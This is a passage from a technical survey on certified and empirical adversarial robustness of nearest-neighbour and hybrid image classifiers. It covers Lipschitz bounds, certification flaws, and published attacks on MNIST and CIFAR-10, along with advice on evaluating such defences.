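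A better comparison holds the features fixed. Suppose a network with L = 1 places an image at (0, 1) in a two-dimensional feature space. The nearest stored example of the right class is at (3, 1), and the nearest of the wrong class is at (3, −1). The distances are 3 and √13 ≈ 3.61, so half the margin is only 0.30. An output layer that separates the classes along the horizontal axis can certify a radius of 1, the image's distance from that axis. The bisector bound also gives 1, because the axis is the bisector of the two stored examples. The half-margin bound can therefore miss most of the robustness that the features provide when stored examples are far from the image.

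Sitawarin and Wagner used the half-margin bound. They believed that Lipschitz networks could learn larger margins with 1-NN than with logits at high accuracy, but they did not test this on a shared set of features.

### Limiting how far each layer can stretch

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1.

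The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often a poor estimate of an ordinary network's true constant. Ten layers that can each stretch a vector by a factor of 2 give a bound of 1,024, but the true constant may be far lower because the directions that each layer stretches most need not line up. Most designs avoid the problem by holding every layer to a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the limit.

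One method adds a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The penalty is zero only if the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. A square matrix of this kind is called orthogonal, and it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Because training balances the penalty against the classification loss, W ends up close to orthogonal but may still stretch some vectors.

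A stricter method is parameterisation, which trains an unrestricted matrix θ and computes W from it with a formula that keeps the Lipschitz constant of W at or below 1. The simplest formula divides θ by its spectral norm. Another takes the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. Manifold optimisation instead starts with an orthogonal W and keeps it orthogonal at every training step.

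The guarantee also depends on the program that computes it. Many implementations estimate a spectral norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early makes L too small and the certificate too large. If each of ten layers has a true norm of 1.1 but the program estimates it as 1, the certificate can be too large by a factor of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

Such errors have occurred in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a method of training certified networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on some of the certified images.

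Rounding causes a separate problem, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers have limited precision. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program that itself used exact arithmetic. An adversary who controlled a network's weights could make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. To fix this, Murray bounds the rounding error separately and allows for it in the certificate.

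### The Lipschitz autoencoder

Sitawarin and Wagner chose an autoencoder because its features had done well in their attack tests. They kept the earlier architecture but made the encoder a Lipschitz network with L = 1, using Qian and Wegman's training method for networks that do not expand l2 distances. Their loss for a training image x is

‖f(x) − x‖² − min{ min over x̂ in B of ‖f_b(x) − f_b(x̂)‖², T }

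Here f(x) is the reconstructed image, f_b(x) is the output of the narrow bottleneck layer, and B contains the images in x's training batch that have a different label. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second rewards distance between x and the closest image of another class, up to a threshold T. If T is 4, moving that image from a squared distance of 1 to 3 lowers the loss by 2, but moving it from 4 to 9 does not change the loss.

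After training, they ran 1-NN on the raw pixels and on four layers of the encoder. The last three columns of the table give the share of test images that are classified correctly and remain so under any change below the stated l2 norm.

| Features searched | Clean accuracy | Average certificate | Changes below 0.5 | Below 1 | Below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.83% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% | 9.8% |
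| First layer | 97.01% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% | 6.6% |
| Second layer | 97.23% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Third layer | 97.45% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Bottleneck | 97.52% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Moving from raw pixels to the learned bottleneck features raised clean accuracy by 0.69 percentage points, a net gain of 69 of the 10,000 test images. It also reduced the certificate by more than half, and the number of images certified against changes below 1 fell from 4,059 to one.

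The paper's introduction reports the first layer's average of 0.86 as the certified result. This guarantee is valid, but 1-NN on pixels has a better one without a network, and its clean accuracy is only 0.18 points lower. The pixel search is more accurate here than in the attack tests (94.6%) because it uses one neighbour instead of 75.

Compared with earlier certified defences, the first layer was in the middle of the range. ABS had an average bound of 0.69 with 99% clean accuracy, and Lipschitz-margin training, which certifies logits, had an average bound of 1.02 with about 95% clean accuracy.

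### Why the certificate shrank

Sitawarin and Wagner attribute the decline to the encoder shrinking distances. Holding L to 1 prevents a layer from stretching distances but not from shrinking them. For example, a layer may preserve differences in one direction and halve them in another, so five such layers reduce a difference in the second direction to 1/32 of its original size. ReLU also discards differences, since it turns both −1 and −3 into 0. As images of different classes move closer together, the margin falls, but the certificate still divides it by 2.

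The network has to shrink some distances, because one that preserved them all would return the same neighbours as a search on pixels. With L = 1, no wrong-class example can be further away in feature space than in pixel space, so the certificate cannot exceed half the pixel distance to the nearest wrong-class example. To improve on the pixel certificate, the network has to reduce an image's distance to its own class by more than it reduces the distance to other classes.

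The autoencoder's loss encourages this only indirectly. It has no term for the distance to the nearest right-class example, although Sitawarin and Wagner say that the reconstruction term is needed to cluster images of the same class. The separation term uses the closest wrong-class image in one batch, whereas the nearest-neighbour search covers all 60,000 training images, where the closest wrong-class image is usually much nearer.

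A smaller certificate does not always mean less robustness. If a network halves every distance, m halves, but an attacker needs twice as large a change to move the features by a given amount. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.5, and m/(2L) stays the same. A defender who still assumes L = 1 would calculate half the correct certificate. We therefore cannot tell from the table how much of the decline is a real loss of robustness and how much comes from overestimating L.

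The only attack result is for the first layer, where the successful changes found by the heuristic gradient attack had a mean norm of 1.82. That is more than twice the average certificate of 0.86, and the average size of the smallest successful change lies between the two. The gap arises partly because the half-margin bound is usually too pessimistic, partly because the certificate assumes that the features always move as far as L allows, and partly because the attack is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

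### Votes among several neighbours

Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that a larger k gives more robustness, but they left larger values of k out of their proof because they expected the bound to be much harder to compute and possibly looser.

One simple bound guarantees that the whole set of neighbours stays the same. Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, proves it for a distance that varies from place to place. Suppose a change δ to the input alters its distance to every stored example by at most κ‖δ‖. Two examples then keep their order if their distances differ by more than 2κ‖δ‖. This gives two results:

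- The 1-NN label is safe if 2κ‖δ‖ is less than the distance to the nearest "miss" (an example of any other class) minus the distance to the nearest "hit" (an example of the predicted class).
- The k nearest neighbours, and therefore their vote, are safe if 2κ‖δ‖ is less than the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th smallest distances.

For Euclidean distance on learned features, κ is just L, and the hit-and-miss result is the certificate above.

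The condition on the set of neighbours is much stricter than a vote requires. Suppose the nearest right-class examples are at distances 3, 3.5 and 4, the nearest wrong-class examples are at 3.2, 5 and 5.5, and κ = 1. With k = 1, the certificate is (3.2 − 3)/2 = 0.1. With k = 3, the third and fourth neighbours are at 3.5 and 4, so no change smaller than 0.25 can reverse their order.

The vote itself stays correct under larger changes. To win a vote among three, the attacker needs two wrong-class examples closer than the second-nearest right-class one. The second-nearest wrong-class example is at distance 5 and the second-nearest right-class one is at 3.5, so this requires a change of at least (5 − 3.5)/2 = 0.75. For any odd k, the same argument compares the (k + 1)/2-th nearest example of each kind, which is the 38th for 75 neighbours. This bound takes little more work than the one for k =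 1, but it can still be well below the smallest successful change.

By contrast, the gap between the 75th and 76th neighbours is usually tiny. At the local intrinsic dimension of MNIST pixels (12.87), the 76th neighbour is about 0.1% further away than the 75th. If the 75th is at distance 7, the gap is about 0.007, and the set of 75 neighbours is guaranteed to stay the same only for changes smaller than about 0.004.

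Such a constant can also be loose, as it is in Touza's own system. That system gives each query its own distance function, so a small change to the query alters both its position and how the system measures distance from it. With the parameter limits used in the experiments, the formula gives a κ of at least about 1,200, so a margin of 2 would certify a radius of less than 0.001.

The training objective rewarded larger gaps between hits and misses. On thirteen datasets, moderate random noise still lowered the system's accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 3.8 for plain Euclidean distance. Touza blames the learned distances, which usually led the system to select k = 1. The experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

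### Learned distances

If the feature extractor is a single linear layer, the defender can do better than dividing by L. Wang and colleagues take this approach in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, where the search uses Euclidean distance after a linear transformation G. Such a distance is known as a Mahalanobis distance. Let M = GᵀG, and let a and b be the transformed distances from x to a right-class example z and a wrong-class example z′. The same algebra as for plain Euclidean distance puts the boundary between the two examples at a distance of

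(b² − a²) / (2‖M(z′ − z)‖)

from x, measured in the original input space.

Suppose G doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so L = 2. If z is 1 above x and z′ is 3 below it, the margin is 2 and the general certificate is 0.5. The formula gives (9 − 1)/(2 × 4) = 1, which is exact. The general certificate is smaller because it allows for an attacker who moves x in the direction that G doubles, but moving in that direction does not bring x closer to z′ than to z.

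Wang and colleagues describe their method as the first certified defence for kNN with a Mahalanobis distance, and leave non-linear distances to future work. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) has a similar aim. It increases how far each training example can move in any direction in the input space without changing the label of its nearest neighbour. Earlier methods enlarged margins only in the transformed space, where a small change to the input may still cross a wide margin.

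### Certified prototypes

The mathematics for a classifier that searches learned prototypes is the same as for 1-NN, but there are far fewer points to check. Voráček and Hein (2022) used this in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* to calculate better bounds and train the prototypes to increase them.

The bisector formula extends to attackers who use a different norm from the search. For a Euclidean search and an l-infinity attacker, the denominator contains the sum of the absolute differences between the two prototypes instead of their Euclidean distance. Suppose an MNIST image is at Euclidean distance 3 from the right prototype and 5 from the wrong one, and the prototypes are 6 apart and differ by the same amount in all 784 pixels. The boundary is 1.33 away in l2, but an l-infinity attacker can reach it by changing each pixel by only 0.048.

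They also use the fact that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Take a two-pixel image whose first pixel is already black, and suppose the shortest route to the boundary darkens that pixel by 0.18 and brightens the other by 0.24. This route has length 0.3, but the first pixel can't get any darker. If the attacker can change only the second pixel, it has to brighten by 0.375, so the certificate rises from 0.3 to 0.375. This limit is especially useful for MNIST because its images are mostly black.

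*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* reports that these prototypes had the best certified l2 accuracy on MNIST of any deterministic method at the time. At a radius of 1.58, their certified accuracy was about 6 points higher than that of the previous certified prototypes.

Voráček and Hein used LPIPS on CIFAR-10 because pixel distances work too poorly there. LPIPS measures the distance between two images' features in a fixed network, and it agrees better with human judgements of similarity than pixel distances do. The half-margin bound still applies because it needs only the triangle inequality. The LPIPS classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 71.6% and an accuracy of 9.8% under attack.

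These figures are not comparable with results for the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, because the budget here limits the LPIPS distance rather than the pixel change. The network behind LPIPS has no useful Lipschitz bound, so a tiny change to the pixels might exceed the certified LPIPS distance. The certificate covers the neighbour search, but not how easily an attacker can move the features.

### Smoothing features with noise

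A defender can also limit L without rebuilding the network, by averaging its features over many noisy copies of the image. Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each pixel. Moving the image slightly moves the centre of the noise, but the two clouds of noisy copies still overlap almost completely. The averaged features therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at most

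√(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.80/σ

whatever network produced them.

This suits few-shot classification, where a system recognises new classes from a handful of examples. A common method averages the features of each class's examples and assigns an image to the class with the nearest average. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the Lipschitz constant L is about 3.2, so a margin of 0.5 gives a certificate of about 0.08. Vectors of length at most 1 cannot be more than 2 apart, so no certificate at this noise level can exceed 0.31. More noise raises that limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

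Randomised smoothing of ordinary classifiers works in a similar way. It takes a vote over the labels of noisy copies of the input, and Brau and colleagues show that its certificate is also a Lipschitz bound. The system can't compute the averages exactly, so it estimates them from samples, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. According to Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) in *LipNeXt*, certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network.

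### Current Lipschitz networks

Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that their certificate would work on larger datasets only with networks that preserve distances better. Such networks now exist, but their designers use them with ordinary output layers.

LipNeXt replaces convolutions with simpler operations. Hu and colleagues prove that if a filter acts on a single channel and wraps around at the edges of the image, it preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer compare neighbouring positions.

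Instead of applying ReLU, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the numbers in each vector and leaves the rest unchanged. This preserves the vector's length but not always its distance from other vectors, since 1 and −1 both become 1. The network can therefore still bring the features of different images closer together.

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, on CIFAR-10. All certified figures are for l2 changes. The networks in the lower two rows were also trained on images from a diffusion model.

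| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | None | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | None | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | Generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | Generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt's 81.7% appears to be the best certified CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 36/255. However, that budget is only 0.14. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each pixel value by less than one step out of 255. Even the largest budget in the table, 0.42, is below the 0.5 that researchers usually use to measure l2 robustness with attacks. LipNeXt's lead over BRONet narrows from 3.4 points at the smallest budget to 1.3 at the largest.

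Extending these methods to large pretrained encoders would be difficult because many use attention layers, which combine parts of an image using weights that depend on the image itself. A standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, a network built from such layers, with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

A neighbour search could use the features of a network like LipNeXt directly, and the m/(2L) certificate would hold. But training these networks enlarges the gaps between logits, which doesn't ensure large margins between stored examples. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Brau and colleagues report testing this combination.

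*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* comes closer, using learned prototypes on a network trained to limit stretching. On MNIST, it kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.2. But the training enforces the limit only on random noise around the training images, so the paper describes the robustness as empirical, not certified. Random noise is a weak check in high dimensions because a random change of length 1 to a 784-dimensional MNIST image typically moves it only about 1/28 in any particular direction. If a network stretched one direction by a factor of 10 and ignored all the others, such noise would usually move its features by about 0.36, well within a limit of 1, but an attacker who knew the direction could move them by 10 with a change of the same length.

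## How attacks on nearest-neighbour defences work, and what they showed

Most hybrids have no useful certificate, because nothing limits how much their networks can amplify a small change to the image. Claims about their robustness therefore depend on testing them with attacks, and a neighbour search is unusually hard to attack well. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner built a stronger attack and ran it against their own defence and two others on MNIST. It needed smaller changes to fool each of the three than the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool an adversarially trained network with no neighbour search.

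### Too many regions to check

A vote has no useful gradient, so an attacker might instead check every region of the input space where the vote gives the wrong label. For 1-NN these regions are Voronoi cells, one for each stored example. For larger k, each possible set of k nearest neighbours has its own region, called an order-k Voronoi cell. Yang and colleagues note that n stored examples can produce up to n-choose-k cells, each with up to k(n − k) flat boundaries.

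With 2,000 stored examples, there are at most 2,000 cells for k = 1, about 1.3 billion for k = 3 and about 265 trillion for k = 5. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST and k = 75, the limit is about 10²⁴⁹. Many of these cells are empty, because no input has exactly that set of k examples as its nearest neighbours, but finding out which cells are empty also takes computation.

### The exact answer for one neighbour

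When k = 1 and the classifier uses no network, an attacker can compute the smallest successful change to an image x exactly. For each wrong-class example, a convex quadratic programme finds the shortest change δ that moves x closer to that example than to any right-class example. Each right-class example adds one condition, which is linear in δ because the points equally far from two examples form a flat boundary, their bisector. The attacker then uses the shortest of these changes.

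For each MNIST image, about 54,000 training examples belong to other classes, and each requires solving a separate optimisation problem. Wang and colleagues made this practical in 2019 by starting with the nearest examples and skipping any whose lower bound on the required change exceeded the smallest change found so far. This left an average of 2.5 problems to solve per image. Each solution depended on only about 50 of some 7,600 conditions, so their solver adjusted one condition at a time. Computing the exact smallest changes for 100 images took about three minutes.

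They compared the exact mean with the estimates from other methods on the same 100 images:

| Method for 1-NN on MNIST pixels | Mean l2 norm |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from bisectors | 1.370 |
| Exact minimum | 1.491 |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed version of 1-NN | 1.616 |
| Best of ten straight lines towards wrong-class examples | 1.755 |
| One straight line towards a nearby wrong-class example | 1.851 |
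| Straight line towards the mean of another class | 4.561 |

The straight lines matter because Sitawarin and Wagner had claimed in March 2019 that, when k = 1, searching along the line from x to each wrong-class example finds the smallest change that alters the label. Suppose x is at (0, 0), the only right-class example is at (0, 3) and the only wrong-class example is at (4, 0). Moving x straight towards the wrong-class example changes the label after a distance of 0.875, but moving it parallel to the line between the two examples reaches the boundary after only 0.7. Wang and colleagues show that the distance found by the straight-line search can be too large by any factor.

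Attacks can greatly overestimate the smallest change needed to fool a classifier. On the nine datasets that Yang and colleagues used, an attack that moved inputs towards nearby wrong-class examples found changes 1.2 to 2.9 times the true minimum for 1-NN. On one set of clothing images, a gradient attack on a smoothed classifier found changes 6.4 times the minimum.

For larger k, the attacker has to choose a group of examples. To win a vote among three neighbours in a two-class problem, the altered image must be closer to two chosen wrong-class examples than to every right-class example except one. There are too many such groups to try them all, so Wang and colleagues try a few promising ones and separately calculate a lower bound on the change needed. On MNIST images of 0 and 8, the lower bound fell slightly from 2.27 at k = 1 to 2.18 at k = 9, while the change the attack needed grew from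 2.49 to 3.79. We cannot tell from these numbers alone whether using more neighbours made the classifier more robust or only made the attack less effective.

Neither exact method works on a hybrid. The Voronoi cells are in feature space, so the features f(x + δ) must satisfy the linear conditions. Because f is a neural network, those conditions are not linear in δ, and the images that satisfy them may form curved or disconnected regions. A quadratic programme cannot describe such regions, so attacks on hybrids have to use gradients and may miss the smallest change.

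### Pulling features towards another class

Sitawarin and Wagner published the first strong gradient attack on nearest-neighbour defences in March 2019, to test Papernot and McDaniel's DkNN. The attack takes a group of guide images from one wrong class and alters the input so that enough of them are within range to count as its neighbours, rather than copying the features of a single guide.

For a search on one layer, it minimises

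Σᵢ σ(‖f(gᵢ) − f(x + δ)‖ − η)

plus a penalty on the length of δ, where the gᵢ are the guides and η approximates the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The function σ is a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. A guide well inside the distance η adds almost nothing to the sum, while one well outside adds nearly 1. The smooth step replaces the sharp rule that an example either gets a vote or does not, so the attacker can follow its gradient. For DkNN, the attack adds up the same expression over all the layers.

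With no fixed limit on the l2 norm, this attack reduced DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to zero, using changes with a mean norm of 2.16. Papernot and McDaniel's attack left accuracy at 16.0% and used changes with a mean norm of 3.46. In Sitawarin and Wagner's illustrated example, most of the altered image's neighbours in the first layer still came from the correct class, but almost all its neighbours in the last layer came from the wrong class.

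When Sitawarin and Wagner tested their own defence in June 2019, they switched the attack to Euclidean distance and removed the sigmoid because they had noticed no difference without it. They acknowledged that the attack probably did not find the smallest possible changes, but they knew of no other attack that was efficient and nearly always succeeded.

The attack had two main weaknesses. It chose the guides and the distance η at the start and never updated them, although an image's neighbours change as it moves. It also used only wrong-class guides, so it did nothing to avoid right-class examples that came closer along the way.

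### The improved attack

The 2020 attack by Sitawarin and Wagner minimises

Σᵢ max{wᵢ(‖gᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖²

For a hybrid, the attack measures distances between features instead of pixels. Half the guides come from a wrong class and have w = 1, and the other half are the nearest examples from the right class and have w = −1. The small constant Δ prevents ties, and c sets how strongly the attack favours small changes.

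Suppose η² = 9, and ignore Δ. A wrong-class guide at squared distance 12 adds 3 to the sum because it is too far away to vote. A right-class guide at squared distance 7 adds 2 because it is close enough to vote. A right-class guide at squared distance 10 adds nothing, so the attack does not push it further away. Once every guide is on the intended side of the threshold, only c‖δ‖² remains, so the attack just reduces the size of the change. This loss also avoids the numerical overflow that a sigmoid can cause when distances have no upper limit.

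Other changes address the earlier weaknesses:

- Every few dozen steps, the attack picks new guides and measures η again from the current position of the image.
- It runs several times, starting once from the original image and then from nearby training examples that belong to other classes.
- It starts with more guides than it needs and gradually drops some if it succeeds, because satisfying extra guides can lengthen the change.
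- It checks the real classifier regularly and keeps the shortest successful change seen so far.

The new starting points matter most for hybrids. A search that starts at the original image can get stuck before it finds a wrong label, which Sitawarin and Wagner call a mild case of gradient masking. If the search starts at a wrong-class example instead, it usually has a wrong label from the outset and only needs to move towards the original.

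### A check against the exact answer

Sitawarin and Wagner used plain kNN on MNIST images of 3 and 5 to measure how far the attacks were from the true minimum. They stored 1,000 examples of each digit and attacked 200 test images. The table gives the mean l2 norm and the total running time.

| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, exact | 2.48 (30 hours) | – | – |
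| Yang and colleagues, 50 nearby cells | 2.48 (2 hours) | 2.99 (11 hours) | 3.25 (44 hours) |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 | 3.43 (1 minute) | 3.91 (1 minute) | 3.98 (1 minute) |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 2.75 (5 minutes) | 2.97 (5 minutes) | 3.09 (5 minutes) |

For k = 1, the old attack overestimated the smallest adversarial change by 39% and the new one by 11%. For k = 3 and k = 5, the new attack found slightly smaller changes than Yang and colleagues' approximate method while taking less than 1% of the time. The exact method's 30-hour running time was due more to the software than to the difficulty of the problem, since Wang and colleagues handled 100 images against the full training set in minutes.

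The remaining 11% error is for the easiest case, with one neighbour and no network. No comparable exact answer exists for a hybrid, and adding a network gives the search many more places to get stuck.

### The 2020 re-test

Sitawarin and Wagner then attacked three hybrids on the full MNIST training set. They built each hybrid twice, once on an ordinary network and once on an adversarially trained copy. The single-layer hybrid is their own 2019 design, with k reduced from 75 to 5. Their version of Dubey and colleagues' system searches the MNIST training images, using features from three layers compressed to 64 numbers, and gives all 50 neighbours equal weight. The last three columns show the mean l2 norm of the changes each attack found.

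| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Carlini-Wagner | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | 1.40 | – | – |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | 2.83 | – | – |
| kNN on pixels, k = 5 | 96.71% | – | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN, ordinary features | 98.77% | – | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained features | 97.73% | – | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single layer, ordinary features | 99.10% | – | 2.10 | 1.52 |
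| Single layer, adversarially trained features | 98.71% | – | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues, ordinary features | 98.38% | – | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained features | 96.80% | – | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Under the 2019 attack, the single-layer hybrid on adversarially trained features appeared slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network, at 2.93 against 2.83. The 2020 attack lowered the hybrid's figure to 2.30, below the network's. It also showed Dubey and colleagues' design on ordinary features to be less robust than the undefended network, at 1.26 against 1.40, although the 2019 attack had suggested a clear gain. The 2020 attack succeeded on all 100 images for every classifier, whereas the 2019 attack had failed on three to six images for plain kNN and both single-layer hybrids.

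The single-layer hybrid was still more accurate on clean test images, labelling 98.71% correctly compared with 96.47% for the adversarially trained network. So the hybrid gave up some robustness for accuracy. An adversarially trained network might offer the same trade-off without a neighbour search, though. This one was trained against changes with an l2 norm of up to 3, and training against smaller changes would probably have raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. Sitawarin and Wagner did not test a network trained that way.

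The networks and the hybrids were also tested with different attacks. Every figure in the table is an upper bound, so the true mean for the hybrid is at most 2.30, but the true mean for the network could also be below 2.83. Even if the hybrid's figure were exact, the network would lose its lead only if the Carlini-Wagner attack overestimated its robustness by about 23% or more. That seems unlikely, because the Carlini-Wagner attack was designed for ordinary networks, while the attack on the hybrid overestimates the robustness of even plain 1-NN. A smaller limitation is that the test images differ slightly between classifiers, because each was tested on the first 100 images it labelled correctly.

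The re-test covers only l2 changes on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner left out the l-infinity norm because gradient methods are generally poor at finding the smallest change under it. They caution that their MNIST result does not show that Dubey and colleagues' system must fail on ImageNet.

They also did not retest the strongest claim from 2019, a mean norm of 2.30 for the hybrid on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 features, compared with 1.24 for the network alone. (The match between 2.30 and the new MNIST figure is a coincidence.) The 2019 attack would have to have overestimated the hybrid's robustness by about 85% to account for its whole lead. The largest correction on MNIST was 59%, for Dubey and colleagues' design on ordinary features, and the correction for the single-layer hybrid on adversarially trained features was 28%. An 85% error is possible on a harder dataset, but the MNIST results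 do not show that there was one.

### Credibility scores under attack

The evidence is mixed on whether DkNN's credibility scores can detect adversarial images that its nearest-neighbour vote misclassifies. In March 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner found that rejecting images with credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean MNIST images from 98.8% to 91.2%. At that threshold, 28% of adversarial examples still passed at an l-infinity budget of 0.2, and 43% passed at 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility.

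In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner tried to fool DkNN with high credibility by accepting a change only if nearly all the neighbours came from the wrong class. When about 98% of the neighbours did, the changes had a mean l2 norm of 3.39 and credibility was at least 0.275. When all of them did, the mean norm was 4.03 and credibility was 1, the maximum. Changing DkNN's label without this requirement took a mean norm of only 1.75 or 2.46, depending on the network. The larger changes were plainly visible and made the digits look partly like the wrong class, so Sitawarin and Wagner thought credibility might be useful for filtering out l2 attacks on MNIST. They added that a better attack might prove them wrong.

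*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) already gives some reason for doubt. It reports a mean credibility of 0.46 for altered MNIST images at a mean l2 norm of 3.0. In one of its tests, a threshold of 0.5 caught 71.4% of the altered images but also rejected 47.5% of the clean ones.

### Imitating the vote with a network

The neighbour search has no gradient, so Li and colleagues train a small network layer to imitate it. If 60 of an image's 75 neighbours are 4s and 15 are 9s, the layer learns to output 0.8 for 4 and 0.2 for 9. These proportions give the attacker more information than the winning label alone, because they show how close the vote is. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack through the network and the imitation layer, and tests the resulting images on the real search.

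This makes standard attacks with a fixed l-infinity budget usable on a hybrid, whereas the 2020 attack searches only for small l2 changes. With BIM, an iterated version of FGSM, the imitation layer reduced DkNN's accuracy on MNIST from 16.8% to about 6%. It also reduced accuracy from 17.9% to 10.2% on SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, and from 16.3% to 12.9% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing.

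The first two starting figures are identical to those Papernot and McDaniel published, so differences between the two implementations may explain part of the drop. The imitation layer didn't always help the attack. Against a single-layer search on Fashion-MNIST, BIM left 5.8% accuracy when it attacked the network alone and 7.5% when it used the imitation layer. The experiments did not include CIFAR-10.

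### Searching outwards from the input

In 2021, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, returned to plain kNN with an attack called GeoAdEx. Earlier exact methods treat the wrong-class cells as a list. GeoAdEx explores the cells around the input in order of distance:

1. Find the order-k cell that contains the input, and measure the distance from the input to each boundary of that cell.
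2. Cross the closest boundary found so far, and add the boundaries of the new cell to the list.
3. Repeat until the closest remaining boundary leads to a cell where the vote is wrong.

Two neighbouring cells differ in one of their k examples. If an input's three nearest neighbours are examples 2, 5 and 6, crossing a boundary might replace 6 with 3. If the search finishes, the distance to the final boundary is exactly the size of the smallest successful change. If it runs out of time, the distance to the last boundary it crossed is still a proven lower bound on that size, and the smallest successful change found so far gives an upper bound.

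The full search is too slow for large, high-dimensional datasets. A faster version considers only a limited number of nearby examples as possible replacements, so it is no longer exact and gives no lower bound. In tests on seven datasets, this version found the smallest mean change on all of them for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four for k = 7. It was sometimes ten times slower than the next-best attack. It uses the 2020 gradient attack to get its first upper bound, so it is partly a refinement of that attack.

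Its results on synthetic Gaussian data show how a weak attack can make a larger k look safer. The table gives the mean norm each attack found:

| Attack | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, approximate | 0.1138 | 0.1776 | 0.2204 |
| Wang and colleagues, approximate | 0.0825 | 0.1195 | 0.1570 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 0.0442 | 0.0463 | 0.0463 |
| GeoAdEx | 0.0426 | 0.0401 | 0.0425 |

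The classifier seems almost twice as robust with seven neighbours as with three when measured with the first attack. GeoAdEx finds no gain, and its changes for k = 7 are about a fifth the size of the first attack's. Where classes overlap, each input has many small wrong-class cells nearby, and methods that check only some cells tend to miss them. On several other datasets, GeoAdEx's changes grew with k, so extra neighbours may help there, though GeoAdEx could also have missed more small cells as k increased.

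Sitawarin and colleagues did not test their method on hybrids that run nearest-neighbour classification on a network's features. The method cannot measure pixel changes through a network, because the cell boundaries are flat only in feature space. But if the network is Lipschitz-constrained, a defender could run the exact version on the features and divide its lower bound by the Lipschitz constant. This would give a certificate for k above 1, which the 2019 certified defence did not provide.

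### Testing a hybrid properly

The attack has to target the features that the search uses. Yu, Gao and Xu show why in *LAFEAT*, which attacks CIFAR-10 networks whose designers had reported high robustness to PGD. They trained a small classifier on the features of a hidden layer and ran PGD against that classifier instead of the network's output. Several of the defences lost much of their accuracy, because the damage to the hidden features carried through to the final label. A network can therefore resist attacks on its output and still have fragile features, so its PGD accuracy could badly mislead a defender choosing a network for a hybrid.

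Agreement between two attacks is weak evidence that either has found the smallest change. In Sitawarin and Wagner's black-box check of June 2019, both attacks found changes of about the same size on the l2-trained network's features, but the 2020 attack found changes 22% smaller on a similar hybrid. A better check is to run the attack on plain 1-NN, where the smallest change can be computed exactly, and report how much larger the attack's changes are. An attack that fails this test should not be trusted on a hybrid, although passing does not guarantee that it will work when a network computes the features.

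The evaluator should find the smallest successful change to each image across all available attacks, then average those changes. The lowest average from any single attack is at least as high, and it is higher when different attacks do best on different images. The evaluator should also repeat the test for several values of k, starting with 1, and treat a steep rise in apparent robustness as k increases as a possible failure of the attack.

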